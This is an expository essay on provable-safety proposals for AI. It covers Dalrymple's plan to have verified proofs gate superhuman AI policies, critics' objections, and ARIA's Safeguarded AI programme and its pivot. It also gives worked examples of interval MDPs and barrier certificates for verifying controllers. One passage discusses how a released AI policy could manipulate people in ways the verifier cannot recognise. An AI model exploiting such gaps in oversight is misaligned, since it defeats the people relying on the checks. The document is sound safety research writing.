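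The 2024 thesis offers two ways around this. Developers could compress the large model into a smaller network that they can verify, or check the large model's actions while it runs. In the second case, a verifier has to confirm before each action that a simple backup controller could still return the system to a safe state after it. If the verifier can't confirm this in time, the backup controller takes over. The household robot could move towards the stairs only while it could still brake before reaching them. If recovery is possible at the start, and every permitted action leaves it possible, then by induction it always remains possible. Nobody has to analyse the large network, but the method requires a safe fallback, which is missing when an action can't be undone, such as sending a message.

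Hatfield-Dodds makes the more serious objection that a world model only moves the problem, since developers then have to convince people that the model matches the real world. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro propose requiring DNA synthesis machines to prove that the DNA they produce is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds compares this to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since scientists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does.

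The proposal moves the problem from the network to a world model partly because experts can read and correct a world model, which they can't do with billions of network weights. Dalrymple also argues that scientific principles are vastly simpler than engineering blueprints. This is an advantage where the science is settled, but it helps much less with DNA, because the experts who audit the model don't know the missing facts either.

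Existing uses of formal verification are much more modest than the proposals. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a property checker to search the design of its landing navigation system exhaustively for errors. The result covered the design, but not the descent through the atmosphere or the possibility of a defective transistor. Verifying a system's effects on people would also require data that nobody has. A map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, that scientists published in 2024 filled 1.4 petabytes.

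Supporters of provable safety accept most of these difficulties, but they deny that a proof requires a detailed simulation. Engineers can design a machine so that its safety is easy to prove, and they can often bound its behaviour without predicting it exactly. Consider a weight of mass m on a spring of stiffness k. If x is its displacement, v its velocity and a its acceleration, then ma = −kx. Its energy is

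E = ½mv² + ½kx²,

and this never changes, because its rate of change is v(ma + kx), which is zero. Since ½mv² can't be negative, the displacement can never exceed √(2E/k). This bounds the motion forever, for every starting position and speed with that energy, and nobody had to calculate a trajectory.

The argument works because physicists know the equation of motion and a quantity that it conserves. Biologists have no comparable law for how a new virus affects a human body. Physicists' very precise knowledge of the fundamental laws behind everyday phenomena, which supporters also cite, doesn't by itself provide usable models at larger scales. Simulating the quantum behaviour of a cube of material one nanometre across can take days on hundreds of processor cores, and chemists still can't reliably predict whether a material will be a superconductor.

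Software is easier to model because its behaviour is digital and people wrote the rules. Still, proving that a program meets its specification does not prove that it never damages anything else. A proof of that would have to describe everything else, including, for example, a database server on the internet with an unknown bug that an ordinary request can trigger.

A cautious modeller can deal with the server by counting any interaction outside the model as harmful. This keeps the guarantee sound, just as counting unexamined states as failures does. But the certified system can then do only what the model covers, and sceptics wonder whether such a system would be useful enough to justify the effort. They doubt, for example, that this approach could prove that an AI-designed factory for building robots is safe.

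More capable AI would help with some of this. It can search for proofs, and the proof checker catches its mistakes. It can also draft world models, but no checker can compare a draft with the world, so experiments and expert judgement remain necessary.

Some people who like the plan have criticised its lack of prototypes. They suggested starting with a simple video game like Super Mario, writing its world model with credal sets and proving something about a trained agent. If this were easy, sceptics would have a concrete example to examine, and if it were hard, the proposal would have a problem that better physics could not fix. About two years later, one of the people who had promoted the idea knew of no public attempt, and still considered this the main reason not to recommend the approach to policymakers. The criticism seems right to me, since a game removes every difficulty of physical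 modelling and would have tested the rest of the plan with few resources.

### Specifying catastrophe and manipulation

A proof also needs a specification. In the 2023 post, Dalrymple wants to specify only the absence of a catastrophe, perhaps with a few limited tasks such as supplying clean water, rather than human values. This would give people time to work on the harder problem of what AI systems should ultimately aim for. Such a specification might protect people's lives without defining a good life, much as a limit on sound levels protects people's hearing without defining good music. Dalrymple acknowledges that the absence of a catastrophe is still hard to specify, because someone has to connect human concepts with physical events.

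One commenter raised the possibility of AI-generated propaganda that makes everyone effectively insane, a catastrophe with no obvious physical counterpart to sound level. A specification that rules this out apparently has to distinguish manipulation from honest persuasion. The commenter suspected that nobody can do so without first specifying human values or settling what counts as good reasoning.

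Dalrymple replied that the superhuman system would only submit a proof that a policy meets the specification, and would have no opportunity to argue with people about values. People would already have settled the specification with the help of AI systems no smarter than themselves.

The released policy could still manipulate people. To prevent this, Dalrymple proposes that developers score policies during the search in a way that penalises outcomes that diverge from what would have happened if no powerful AI had acted. The world model should also treat human behaviour with high Knightian uncertainty. If the model allows people to react to a message in many different ways, no particular reaction is guaranteed, and leaving people alone becomes the best way to keep the worst-case divergence small. Dalrymple concedes that someone could deliberately replace this part of the world model with a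 detailed model of how people respond to language. He classifies that as misuse and relies on international control of computing hardware to prevent it.

The commenter then asked how to define divergence. Anything useful an AI system does will affect people's lives in many ways, so the score has to penalise some effects and not others. Supplying a town with clean water, for example, will change where people live and what they talk about. Another participant answered that propaganda might be unnecessary in a world that had already agreed to follow the system's plans, but admitted that this didn't directly answer the question.

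Dalrymple's scoring rules would weaken a system's incentive to manipulate people, but they wouldn't enable the verifier to recognise manipulation, and a policy could still change people's beliefs as a side effect. Specifying only the absence of catastrophe is more promising for disasters that leave a physical trace, such as the release of a pathogen, than for manipulation, where the commenter's objection remains unanswered.

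### ARIA's programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) hired Dalrymple as a programme director to develop the proposal. ARIA (2024) announced the programme with three technical areas and a first funding call of £3.5 million. The total budget is £59 million.

The 2024 thesis described three areas of work. One would develop the language for world models, specifications and proofs. Another would use machine learning to train a controller for a complex system, in simulation, and prove bounds on its safety. The controller also had to perform better than uncertified alternatives. The third would apply such systems, for instance to balancing an electricity grid. Dalrymple wanted applications where scientists already understood the main processes and could measure and predict them. This was sensible for a first demonstration, but success would have provided little evidence about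 whether the approach could work for DNA or propaganda.

His larger political aim was for successful demonstrations to persuade AI developers around the world to use their most powerful systems only behind gatekeepers. In his simplified game-theoretic model, whether such an agreement could hold depended on how long it had to last and how much economic value the gatekept systems would provide in the meantime. He hoped that it would need to last less than 15 years and that the systems would provide more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI.

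In late 2025, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning area, for which it had planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page, it had already funded an initial phase in which teams developed full proposals. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the last four or five frontier models had exceeded his expectations. He now expected general-purpose AI to acquire many of the necessary skills soon without a dedicated team. He also thought ARIA would more likely than not have selected none of the applicants.

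ARIA then changed the applications area, dropping a planned funding call for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical processes, and turning to cybersecurity. One reason, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, was that AI progress had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. ARIA now funds eight projects, with £22 million in total, to find out whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director.

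Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the new programme thesis of May 2026, moves the £18 million to modelling and verification tools. Ammann writes that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely, and that the programme will instead try to make society more resilient. She also accepts part of the critics' argument about trust. As AI systems produce more of the proofs, the main danger becomes errors in the specifications and assumptions, which people have to audit with particular care. Someone who receives a proof also needs good reason to believe that it describes the system in front of them.

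The later version of the thesis keeps the earlier one's mathematical goal of a modelling language whose state spaces need only be σ-compact, meaning that countably many compact pieces cover the space. For positions and speeds, compact means closed and bounded. The 10-metre corridor is compact. An endless corridor isn't, but it is σ-compact, because its first metre, first two metres, first three metres and so on together cover it. Both corridors contain uncountably many states. Compact pieces are convenient because finitely many cells of any chosen size can cover them, as the 76 cells did.

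Some infinite-dimensional spaces also meet the σ-compactness condition, such as the space of temperature profiles along the corridor whose slope stays within some finite limit. The space of all continuous profiles does not. The condition concerns only which systems the language can describe, and a proof about one of those systems may still be impractical.

The pivot is weak evidence about whether the original plan could work. ARIA cancelled the £18 million award before choosing a recipient, so nobody tried to verify a controller under it. Dalrymple's stated reason was that the necessary AI skills would arrive anyway. If he is right, proofs will become easier to find, but that doesn't resolve the doubts about world models.

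The move to cybersecurity fits the critics' view that proofs work best in systems whose rules people wrote. It also has a precedent in HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA that produced verified software for real vehicles, including a manned helicopter. Ammann reports that verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers. But ARIA gives different reasons for the move. It considers the threat of AI-assisted cyberattacks urgent, and Dalrymple adds that results come faster in information technology. Control of physical systems remains a later goal. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on the safety of AI itself. A proof that a firewall works, for example, would be valuable but wouldn't show whether an AI system elsewhere pursues the right goal.

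The fading hope for consensus limits Dalrymple's 2023 reply that a loose bound leads to a harmless failure because the policy stays contained. This holds for developers who use a gatekeeper and abide by its results, but a competitor can still release a similar system without any proof.

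## A noisy controller reduced to a finite grid

The corridor robot in the previous section moved without randomness, so the verifier only had to work out which cells the robot could reach from each cell. With noise, the robot can move from one cell to many others with different probabilities, and these probabilities depend on where in the cell it starts. An interval Markov decision process (interval MDP), the model that Dalrymple recommended to his commenter, accounts for this variation by giving each transition probability a lower and an upper bound.

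Suppose the robot now drives along the middle of a corridor with a wall one metre away on either side. Let x be its distance in metres from the centre line, negative on the left. At every step the controller removes a fifth of the deviation, and the uneven floor adds a random shift w:

x′ = 0.8x + w

The shift has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2. The safe set is [−1, 1], and the question is how likely the robot is to hit a wall within ten steps if it starts on the centre line.

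This system is simple enough to analyse without a grid, and the result can be used to check the grid's answer. If the walls are ignored, x stays normally distributed with mean 0. Its variance v rises towards the solution of v = 0.64v + 0.04, which is 1/9, so the standard deviation never exceeds a third of a metre. The walls are therefore always at least three standard deviations from the mean, and the probability of being beyond them at any given step is at most 0.27%. The probability of crossing a wall within ten steps is then at most 2.7%. This shortcut depends on linear motion and normal noise. If a neural network replaced the factor 0.8, the shortcut would no longer work, but the grid method would still apply.

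### Bounding the moves between cells

From a point x in the cell [0.5, 1], the robot hits the right-hand wall if the shift w is greater than 1 − 0.8x. At x = 0.5 the shift has to exceed 0.6, or three standard deviations, which has a probability of 0.0013. At x = 1 it has to exceed 0.2, or one standard deviation, which has a probability of 0.159. The probabilities for all other points in the cell lie between these two values, so the interval [0.0013, 0.159] covers the whole cell. If the verifier halves the cell, the probability is at most 0.023 from the lower half and between 0.023 and 0.159 from the upper half.

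Since the corridor is symmetric, each cell can be merged with its mirror image on the left. A coarse grid then has an inner cell, within 0.5 metres of the centre line, and an outer cell, between 0.5 metres and the wall. The verifier adds one more state, "outside", for a robot that has hit a wall. No transition leads out of it, because later good behaviour doesn't undo the failure. The complete set of intervals is:

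| From | To inner | To outer | To outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner | 69.1% to 98.8% | 1.2% to 30.7% | 0% to 0.1% |
| Outer | 6.7% to 69.1% | 30.7% to 78.9% | 0.1% to 15.9% |

A transition probability can peak inside a cell rather than at one of its ends. The probability of staying in the outer cell is 30.7% from x = 0.5 and 77.4% from x = 1, but it peaks at 78.9% near x = 0.94. A verifier that checked only the two ends would store an interval that excludes the true probability for some starting points.

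An interval MDP also has actions, with a separate row of intervals for each one. The robot's controller is fixed, so each cell has only one row. To design a controller, an engineer would give each cell a row for every possible steering command and compute which command to use there.

### Assuming the worst within the intervals

Let V_k(s) be the bound on the probability of hitting a wall within k steps from anywhere in cell s. With no steps left, it is 0 for the inner and outer cells. For "outside" it is always 1. The verifier then works backwards, one step at a time:

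V_{k+1}(s) = max over γ of Σ γ(s′) V_k(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next cells s′, and γ ranges over every probability distribution that respects the intervals in the row for s. This procedure is called robust value iteration. To find the maximum, the verifier gives each cell the minimum probability its interval requires, then assigns the remaining probability to the worst cells first, up to the maximum each interval allows.

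From the outer cell, 15.9% goes outside and 6.7% has to go to the inner cell, which leaves 77.4% for the outer cell. From the inner cell, 0.1% goes outside, 30.7% goes to the outer cell and 69.1% stays. The two bounds therefore follow

V_{k+1}(outer) = 0.159 + 0.774 V_k(outer) + 0.067 V_k(inner)

V_{k+1}(inner) = 0.0013 + 0.307 V_k(outer) + 0.691 V_k(inner)

After one step the inner cell's bound is 0.1%, after two it is 5%, and after ten it is 60%.

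To design a controller, the verifier finds the worst distribution for each action, then picks the action whose worst case is best. The resulting controller uses the same action throughout a cell.

### Why the bound is sound

The proof must show that the true probability of failure p_k(x) is at most V_k(s) for every point x in the cell s. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) states a theorem of this form for neural network controllers. The standard proof is by induction on the number of steps.

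With no steps left, both sides are 0 in the safe cells. Now assume the claim holds for k steps, and let T(s′ | x) be the true probability of moving from the point x to the cell s′. Then

p_{k+1}(x) ≤ Σ T(s′ | x) V_k(s′) ≤ V_{k+1}(s)

The first inequality replaces the failure probability at each possible next position with the bound for the cell that contains it, which by assumption is at least as large. The second holds because the true distribution T respects the intervals, so the maximum over all distributions that respect them can't be smaller than the value under T.

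As in the noiseless corridor, soundness doesn't depend on the size of the cells. The proof requires the true distribution from each point to lie within the stored intervals, which is essentially how *Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) defines a sound abstraction. Any cell that overlaps the unsafe region must count as entirely unsafe. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic and, when there is no deadline, a correct rule for stopping the iteration. Real tools have violated both assumptions. If the noise distribution is unknown and engineers estimate the intervals from data, the result holds only with some statistical confidence.

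### From 82% to 4%

The crudest possible grid treats the whole safe set as one cell. The worst one-step probability of failure is then 15.9%, from a robot touching the wall. Assuming this value at every step gives a ten-step bound of

1 − (1 − 0.159)¹⁰ ≈ 82%.

This bound is sound, but useless for a robot whose real failure probability is at most 2.7%. The grid with two merged cells lowered the bound to 60%. Splitting each cell in half produces four cells, and the same calculation then gives a bound of 17%.

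The gap arises because the grid records only the robot's cell, not its exact position. The verifier therefore has to assume the worst point in the cell, which in this example is always the edge nearest the wall. In effect, the calculation moves the robot out to that edge before every step. On the two-cell grid, a robot on the centre line counts as half a metre away from it, and a robot more than half a metre away counts as touching the wall.

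Smaller cells make the pushes smaller. With cells one centimetre wide, each push is at most 0.01 metres, and the controller removes a fifth of its remaining effect at every later step. The pushes therefore add up to at most 0.01/(1 − 0.8) = 0.05 metres, and the next correction reduces this to 0.04 metres. So the grid's bound is at most the probability of straying more than 0.96 metres from the centre line. The calculation that gave 2.7% for the real walls gives 4.0% for this distance.

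| Width of cell (metres) | Merged cells | Intervals to compute | Ten-step bound from the centre line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 82% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 6 | 60% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 20 | 17% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 10,100 | under 4.0% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1,001,000 | under 2.9% |

Refining the grid never lowers the worst one-step collision probability, because a robot touching the wall has a 15.9% chance of hitting it at the next step, and some cell always contains that position. Refinement does change how quickly the robot can reach the wall in the calculation.

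The number of intervals grows roughly with the square of the number of cells, since each cell needs an interval for every cell it might lead to. The last row of the table takes about a hundred times as many intervals as the row above it and improves the result by around one percentage point. In one dimension the computation is still manageable, but three dimensions at 200 slices each would already need up to 64 trillion intervals. Verifiers therefore try to split only the cells whose wide intervals make the result too imprecise, and they skip impossible moves. Abate describes the remaining choice as between slow algorithms that produce small abstractions and fast ones that produce large abstractions.

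### Verifying learned controllers

When the controller is a neural network, the verifier must also determine what the network does throughout each cell. In a continuous model, querying the network gives its output at only one point, and the output may differ at nearby points. COOL-MC, the tool Dalrymple's commenter had in mind, avoids this difficulty by starting from a model that is already finite, so the Markov chain it builds from the network's outputs is exact.

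Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, divide each cell according to the network's choices instead. For a given action, they add a layer to the network whose output is negative exactly when the network chooses that action. They compute bounds on this output over the cell. If the upper bound is negative, the network chooses the action everywhere in the cell, and if the lower bound is positive, the network never chooses the action there. Otherwise they split the cell in two and repeat.

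Their controllers balance a pendulum, whose state is described by two numbers, or a pole on a moving cart, whose state is described by four. The motion is deterministic and known, and the randomness comes from a fault that executes an action twice with probability 0.2. This probability is the same everywhere, so an ordinary MDP is enough. But the network's action can vary within a cell, so the verifier cuts the cell into pieces and assumes the worst case among them.

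Over seven steps, the pendulum needed up to about 160,000 abstract states, rising to 225,000 after 50 rounds of refinement. The pole needed about 75,000. Building and solving the models took roughly 50 minutes for the pendulum and 30 for the pole. Refinement lowered the upper bound on the failure probability in many regions and made it possible to certify starting positions that the first grid had not. For part of the pendulum's starting region, the bound was zero.

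Two years later, Bacci and Parker extended the approach to policies that choose their actions at random, which many training methods produce. Such a policy might brake with probability 0.2 at one point of a cell and 0.7 at another, so they needed an interval for each action's probability. They wrote the policy's network as a system of linear constraints with additional yes-or-no variables, and used an optimisation program to compute the smallest and largest values of its outputs over the cell. If the probability of some action varied by more than a chosen threshold, they split the cell again.

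They chose the cuts by sampling about 1,000 points in the cell and looking for a boundary that separates high probabilities from low ones. Sampling is harmless here because it only determines where the cuts go, and the optimisation program computes the bounds.

Their benchmarks show how much of a reported risk can come from the abstraction. In one, a paddle has to keep a ball bouncing for 20 steps. Rectangular cells, combined with a shortcut that reuses large cells from earlier in the calculation, gave an upper bound of 63% on the probability of failure in 30 minutes. Without the shortcut, the bound fell to 0.6%, but the run took 91 minutes. Octagonal cells, whose diagonal edges fit the states more closely, gave a bound of zero in 33 minutes even with the shortcut. The controller therefore never fails in the model during those 20 steps, but an engineer who had seen only the 63% bound would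 have rejected it.

The second benchmark is a cruise control that must not hit the car in front during seven steps. The bounds ranged from 62%, with 3,776 abstract states and 29 minutes of computing, to 3.1%, with 16,899 states and 152 minutes. Bacci and Parker designed more elaborate polygons to follow the boundaries between the network's decisions, but with the shortcut these gave bounds of around 50%, compared with 8% to 12% for octagons. They suspect that the polygons grouped together large areas that eventually overlapped with the unsafe region.

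The third benchmark, a pendulum with three actions, allowed only six steps. These horizons were generally the longest the method could handle within three hours. For comparison, CoinRun allows 1,000 steps per level.

### Training on the grid

When cutting cells to fit the network takes too much computation, one can instead design the network around the cells. In *Learning on Abstract Domains*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) train a network whose input is the cell rather than the exact state. The network therefore takes the same action everywhere in a cell, and one query per cell determines its behaviour completely.

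The verifier still has to bound where that action leads. Jin and colleagues illustrate this with a car on a hill, in a cell with positions from 0 to 0.2 and velocities from 0 to 0.02. After one step, the car's position lies between 0.11 and 0.39 and its velocity between 0.015 and 0.025. This rectangle of possible states touches four cells, so the finite model includes a transition to each. The model has no probabilities, and an existing model checker can test whether every path through it has the required property.

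On four standard control tasks, the networks performed about as well as conventionally trained ones. Finer cells improved performance but made verification require more computation. The guarantee covers the network together with the program that rounds its inputs to cells, so removing that program after verification would invalidate the guarantee.

Lavaei, Somenzi and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Controller Synthesis for Continuous-Space MDPs via Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, also train on cells, but for systems whose equations nobody has written down. Their algorithm never constructs the finite model. It learns from trial and error which action works best in each cell, and so avoids storing a matrix of transition probabilities. The guarantee comes from a formula for the largest possible difference between the continuous system and its grid version:

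ε = T δ H L

Here T is the number of steps, δ is the diameter of the largest cell, and L is the size of the region that the specification concerns (for the corridor, its width of 2 metres). H is a Lipschitz constant that limits how fast the transition probabilities can change with the state. Lavaei and colleagues show that if a learning algorithm converges when run on the grid, the resulting policy has a probability of success within 2ε of the best possible.

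This guarantee requires knowing H, or at least an upper bound on it, even though the system is supposedly unknown. For a linear system, limits on the coefficients and the noise are enough. Lavaei and colleagues also suggest estimating H from recorded runs, but then the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the estimate. Convergence also holds only in the limit of endless training, so it gives no bound on the policy's error when training stops.

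The formula can also be very loose. In one experiment, the controller had to keep a room between 19°C and 21°C. With cells 0.01 degrees wide, ε was 0.25, so a best achievable probability of 97.5% on the grid gave a guarantee of only 72.9%. With cells 0.05 degrees wide, ε was 1.23. Probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so the formula guaranteed nothing, even though the learned controller's estimated probability of success was about 95%. The guarantee was better in a road-traffic example, reaching 98.4% on the finest grid. Lavaei and colleagues computed the best achievable probabilities from the exact equations, which a user with an unknown system wouldn't have.

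For the corridor robot, H is about 3.2. With ten steps and one-centimetre cells, the formula gives an error of up to 64 percentage points, whereas the interval calculation on the same grid gave a total bound below 4%. The formula applies the worst rate of change everywhere and at every step. The interval calculation uses each cell's own uncertainty, which has little effect in the middle of the corridor, where the robot spends most of its time.

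### What intervals leave out

Intervals also have a weakness, because they bound the probability of reaching each cell separately. This makes no difference in the corridor, because a single distribution, the one from the edge nearest the wall, is the worst in every respect. Gracia and Lahijanian give a two-dimensional example where it matters.

The noise is divided into five equally likely ranges. From a given starting cell, the first range always leads to cell 1 or 2, the second to cell 2 or 3, and so on up to the fifth, which leads to cell 5 or 6. No range is certain to end in one particular cell, so the lower bound on the probability of reaching each cell is zero. The upper bound is 1/5 for cells 1 and 6, which can each be reached from only one range, and 2/5 for the others, which can each be reached from two.

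These intervals permit a distribution with 1/5 in cell 1, 2/5 in cell 2 and 2/5 in cell 3. The real system can't produce this distribution, because noise in the fifth range always leads to cell 5 or 6. If cells 1 to 3 were dangerous, the interval model would allow a 100% chance of entering them, while the true maximum is 60%.

Gracia and Lahijanian propose two richer models. One, a multi-interval MDP, adds bounds on the total probability of moving to a group of cells, such as "at least 1/5 in cells 5 and 6 together". The user chooses the groups, which may overlap. The verifier can then no longer find the worst case by filling up cells in order, so it has to solve a linear optimisation problem for every cell and action at each iteration.

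The second model, a set-valued MDP, keeps track of the noise ranges themselves. Each range c has a fixed probability P(c) and leads to a fixed set of cells, and the calculation assumes the worst cell within that set. For the probability of success, one step of value iteration is simply

Σ P(c) × (lowest current value among the cells that c can reach).

Gracia and Lahijanian prove that, for the same division of states and noise, this model is always at least as tight as a multi-interval MDP, whatever groups the user picks. They tested it on heating systems with a fixed controller, where each room adds one dimension. The results for four rooms, with 20,737 cells, were:

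| Model | Average gap between upper and lower bounds | Time (minutes) | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval MDP | 0.150 | 1.9 | 0.20 |
| Multi-interval MDP | 0.102 | 149 | 0.83 |
| Set-valued MDP | 0.021 | 7.4 | 0.54 |

The guaranteed probability of keeping the temperatures within limits for 15 steps was 86% on average with intervals and 97.5% with the set-valued model. In simulation, the controller succeeded essentially every time.

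The result was even clearer for a vehicle with two state variables. On the finest grid, with 5,626 cells, the set-valued model had less than half the gap of the interval model (0.020 against 0.048), took about 5 minutes instead of 19, and used about a third of the memory. With three state variables and noisier motion, the set-valued model raised the average guarantee from 48% to 71%, but needed twice the time and nearly twice the memory. The multi-interval calculation for this case hadn't finished after six hours. All times are for MATLAB code running on a single processor thread, so the comparison between models is more informative than the times themselves.

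The two-variable vehicle also shows that more cells don't guarantee a better interval bound. When the number of cells rose from 2,026 to 3,601, the interval model's average gap stayed at 0.064. The noise ranges stayed the same, and they limit how precisely this method can bound a transition, however small the cells are.

### How many dimensions

The heating benchmark divides each room's temperature range into 12 slices, which gives 145 cells for two rooms, 1,729 for three and 20,737 for four, including one for leaving the safe set. The extra dimensions also reduce precision. From two rooms to four, the interval model's average gap grew from 0.031 to 0.150, while the set-valued model's grew only from 0.013 to 0.021. Four rooms was the largest case Gracia and Lahijanian tried.

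In *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, which covers a yearly comparison of verification tools, Abate, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2025) write that tools which divide up the state space often struggle with relatively high dimensions. They added smaller versions of the benchmarks so that more tools could take part, reducing a model of an autonomous vehicle from seven continuous variables to three and a building's heating system from seven to one. Even the three-variable vehicle has around 15,000 cells and 99 combinations of speed and steering angle, or some 20 billion possible transitions. The organisers also provided a coarser version of that model.

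Some tools make better use of the available hardware. IMPaCT spreads the computation over many processors, including graphics cards. AMYTISS can recompute transition probabilities whenever it needs them, which saves a great deal of memory but repeats the work at every step. These techniques reduce the time or memory needed for each cell, but not the number of cells, for which a later section gives theoretical lower limits.

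Other tools exploit the structure of the system. IntervalMDP.jl can bound the variables separately when the noise affects them independently, and SySCoRe can first replace the system with one that has fewer variables and account for the resulting error. How much this helps depends on the system. A model of a building splits up fairly naturally because rooms influence mainly their neighbours. There is much less to separate when a neural network steers by position, heading and speed together.

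## Certificates that replace the grid with a function

Abate presents proof certificates as a way to avoid building a finite model. In the first corridor, the certificate was a function V of the state. V was the robot's distance from its charger, and it fell at every step. Noise can push V up at any step, so a proof about a noisy system uses the expected value of V. If the expected value of V after a step is never higher than its value before, the values along a run form a supermartingale, and probability theory gives an upper bound on how often such a sequence reaches a high level. Engineers look for a V that is low where the system starts and high at unsafe states. Many call it a barrier certificate, because V has to rise for a run to reach an unsafe state.

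### Bounding the risk with one function

The basic version lets V rise slightly. Suppose V meets three conditions:

1. V is never negative.
2. V is at least 1 at every unsafe state.
3. From every safe state x, the expected value of V after one step is at most V(x) + c.

Then the probability of failure within N steps is at most

V(start) + cN.

The proof is again by induction on the number of steps. Let p_k(x) be the probability of failing within k steps from x. With no steps left, p₀ is 0 at safe states and 1 at unsafe ones, and V(x) is at least as large in both cases. Now assume that p_k(x) ≤ V(x) + ck for every x. From a safe state,

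p_{k+1}(x) = E[p_k(x′)] ≤ E[V(x′)] + ck ≤ V(x) + c(k + 1).

The condition V(x) ≥ 1 covers unsafe states, where the robot has already failed. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification*, trace this controlled rise to work on continuous-time systems, where such functions were called c-martingales.

The noisy corridor robot moves by x′ = 0.8x + w, where w has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2. It starts on the centre line, and its true probability of hitting a wall within ten steps is at most 2.7%. The simplest candidate is V = x², which equals 1 at the walls. Since w has variance 0.04,

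E[V(x′)] = 0.64x² + 0.04.

So V rises by 0.04 − 0.36x², which is never more than 0.04. With c = 0.04 and V(0) = 0, the ten-step bound is 40%.

This short calculation covers every position in the corridor, but the bound is about fifteen times too high. The rise is largest on the centre line, where the controller has nothing to correct, and the bound adds that worst case at every step. A robot that never steered, with x′ = x + w, would have the same c and so the same 40% bound.

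The function V = x⁴ is flatter near the centre line. Its expected rise is 0.0048 + 0.1536x² − 0.5904x⁴, and completing the square gives

0.0148 − rise ≈ 0.5904(x² − 0.1301)² + 0.00001.

The right-hand side is never negative, so the rise never exceeds 0.0148, and the bound falls to about 15%. A higher power isn't automatically better, though. With x⁶ the bound goes back up, while an exponential function does better than all three powers:

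| V | V(0) | c | Ten-step bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 0 | 0.0400 | 40% |
| x⁴ | 0 | 0.0148 | 15% |
| x⁶ | 0 | 0.0170 | 17% |
| exp(3.7(x² − 1)) | 0.0247 | 0.0060 | 8.4% |

The grid with 100 cells gave a bound below 4.0%, but it needed 10,100 intervals. A function can replace all of them, though the bound is looser unless somebody finds a very good function.

### Polynomials and deadlines

The proof for x⁴ worked because a sum of squares can't be negative. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* automates this kind of argument. A solver searches for both a polynomial certificate and a way to write each condition as a sum of squares. For a fixed controller this is a convex optimisation problem, so the solver can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. The check covers all states without a grid. But the basic method needs polynomial equations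 of motion, and a neural network controller isn't a polynomial. Non-polynomial systems first need simpler functions that bound their behaviour from above and below.

The same work lets the certificate change with the number of steps left. Let U_k(x) be a bound on the probability of failing within k steps. The induction above still works if every U_k is non-negative and at least 1 at unsafe states, and

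U_{k+1}(x) ≥ E[U_k(x′)]

at every safe state. The earlier bound is the special case U_k = V + ck. In the corridor, one can use U_k(x) = a_k + (1 − a_k)x² instead, starting from a₀ = 0 and shrinking 1 − a_k by 4% at each step. After ten steps this gives 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 34%. The functions are still quadratic, but the bound is six percentage points lower than with a fixed one.

In principle, a time-varying certificate can give a tight bound, because the exact probabilities satisfy these conditions, but polynomials can only approximate those probabilities. In the reach-avoid version, the exact probability of success with no steps left is 1 in the goal set and 0 everywhere else. Polynomials are continuous, so they can't reproduce that jump. The method therefore allows small violations of the conditions at each step and subtracts their total from the guaranteed probability of success.

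### Reaching a goal without a deadline

For the corridor robot, any upper bound on the probability of hitting a wall must approach 100% as the number of steps grows. Normally distributed noise has no upper limit, so a shift large enough to push the robot into a wall will eventually occur. Cao and colleagues point out that this rules out any useful certificate of permanent safety for a bounded safe set with such noise. The reach-avoid property can still be proved, because it requires safety only until the robot reaches its target.

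Its certificate uses a number β greater than 1 and has four conditions:

1. V is never negative.
2. V is at most 1 at every initial state.
3. V is at least β at every unsafe state.
4. At every state outside the goal set where V is below β, the expected value of V falls by at least a fixed amount ε > 0 in one step.

Together, they guarantee that the system reaches the goal before any unsafe state with probability at least

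1 − 1/β.

V can't keep falling by ε on average forever, because it can't be negative. With probability 1, a run therefore reaches the goal or a state where V is at least β. At most a fraction 1/β of runs can reach such a state, because otherwise the average value of V would exceed 1, and that average started at 1 or less and has been falling.

Suppose the corridor robot starts anywhere within 0.5 metres of the centre line and has to come within 0.4 metres of it before touching a wall. The function V = 4x² is at most 1 at the start and at least 4 beyond the walls. Outside the goal set, its expected value falls by 1.44x² − 0.16, which is at least 0.07. With β = 4, the robot therefore succeeds with probability at least 75%. The true probability is much closer to 100%, but the 75% bound holds for every allowed starting point, with no time limit on reaching the goal.

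Older methods used one function to prove safety and another to prove progress. According to Cao and colleagues, the safety function has to bound the probability of *ever* leaving the safe set, even after the robot has reached its goal. Such a function would therefore guarantee nothing in this corridor. The single function above, from Žikelić and colleagues, avoids that problem but assumes that the system never leaves the region where V is defined. For 4x², that region is the whole number line. A neural certificate usually covers only a bounded region, so the modeller has to show that the system stays inside it.

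### Training a neural network as the certificate

Nobody can guess a suitable V for a complicated system, so Žikelić, Lechner, Henzinger and Chatterjee represent V as a neural network and train it. Their method alternates between two programs, a learner and a verifier. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, use the same loop:

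1. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy, with no guarantee.
2. The learner trains V on sampled states, with a penalty wherever V violates a condition.
3. The verifier checks the conditions over the entire state space.
4. If the check succeeds, the loop ends and V is a proof. If it finds a real violation, the verifier returns the offending states as counterexamples, and the learner trains on them too.

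The learner may estimate expected values from a few random samples, since only the verifier has to be sound.

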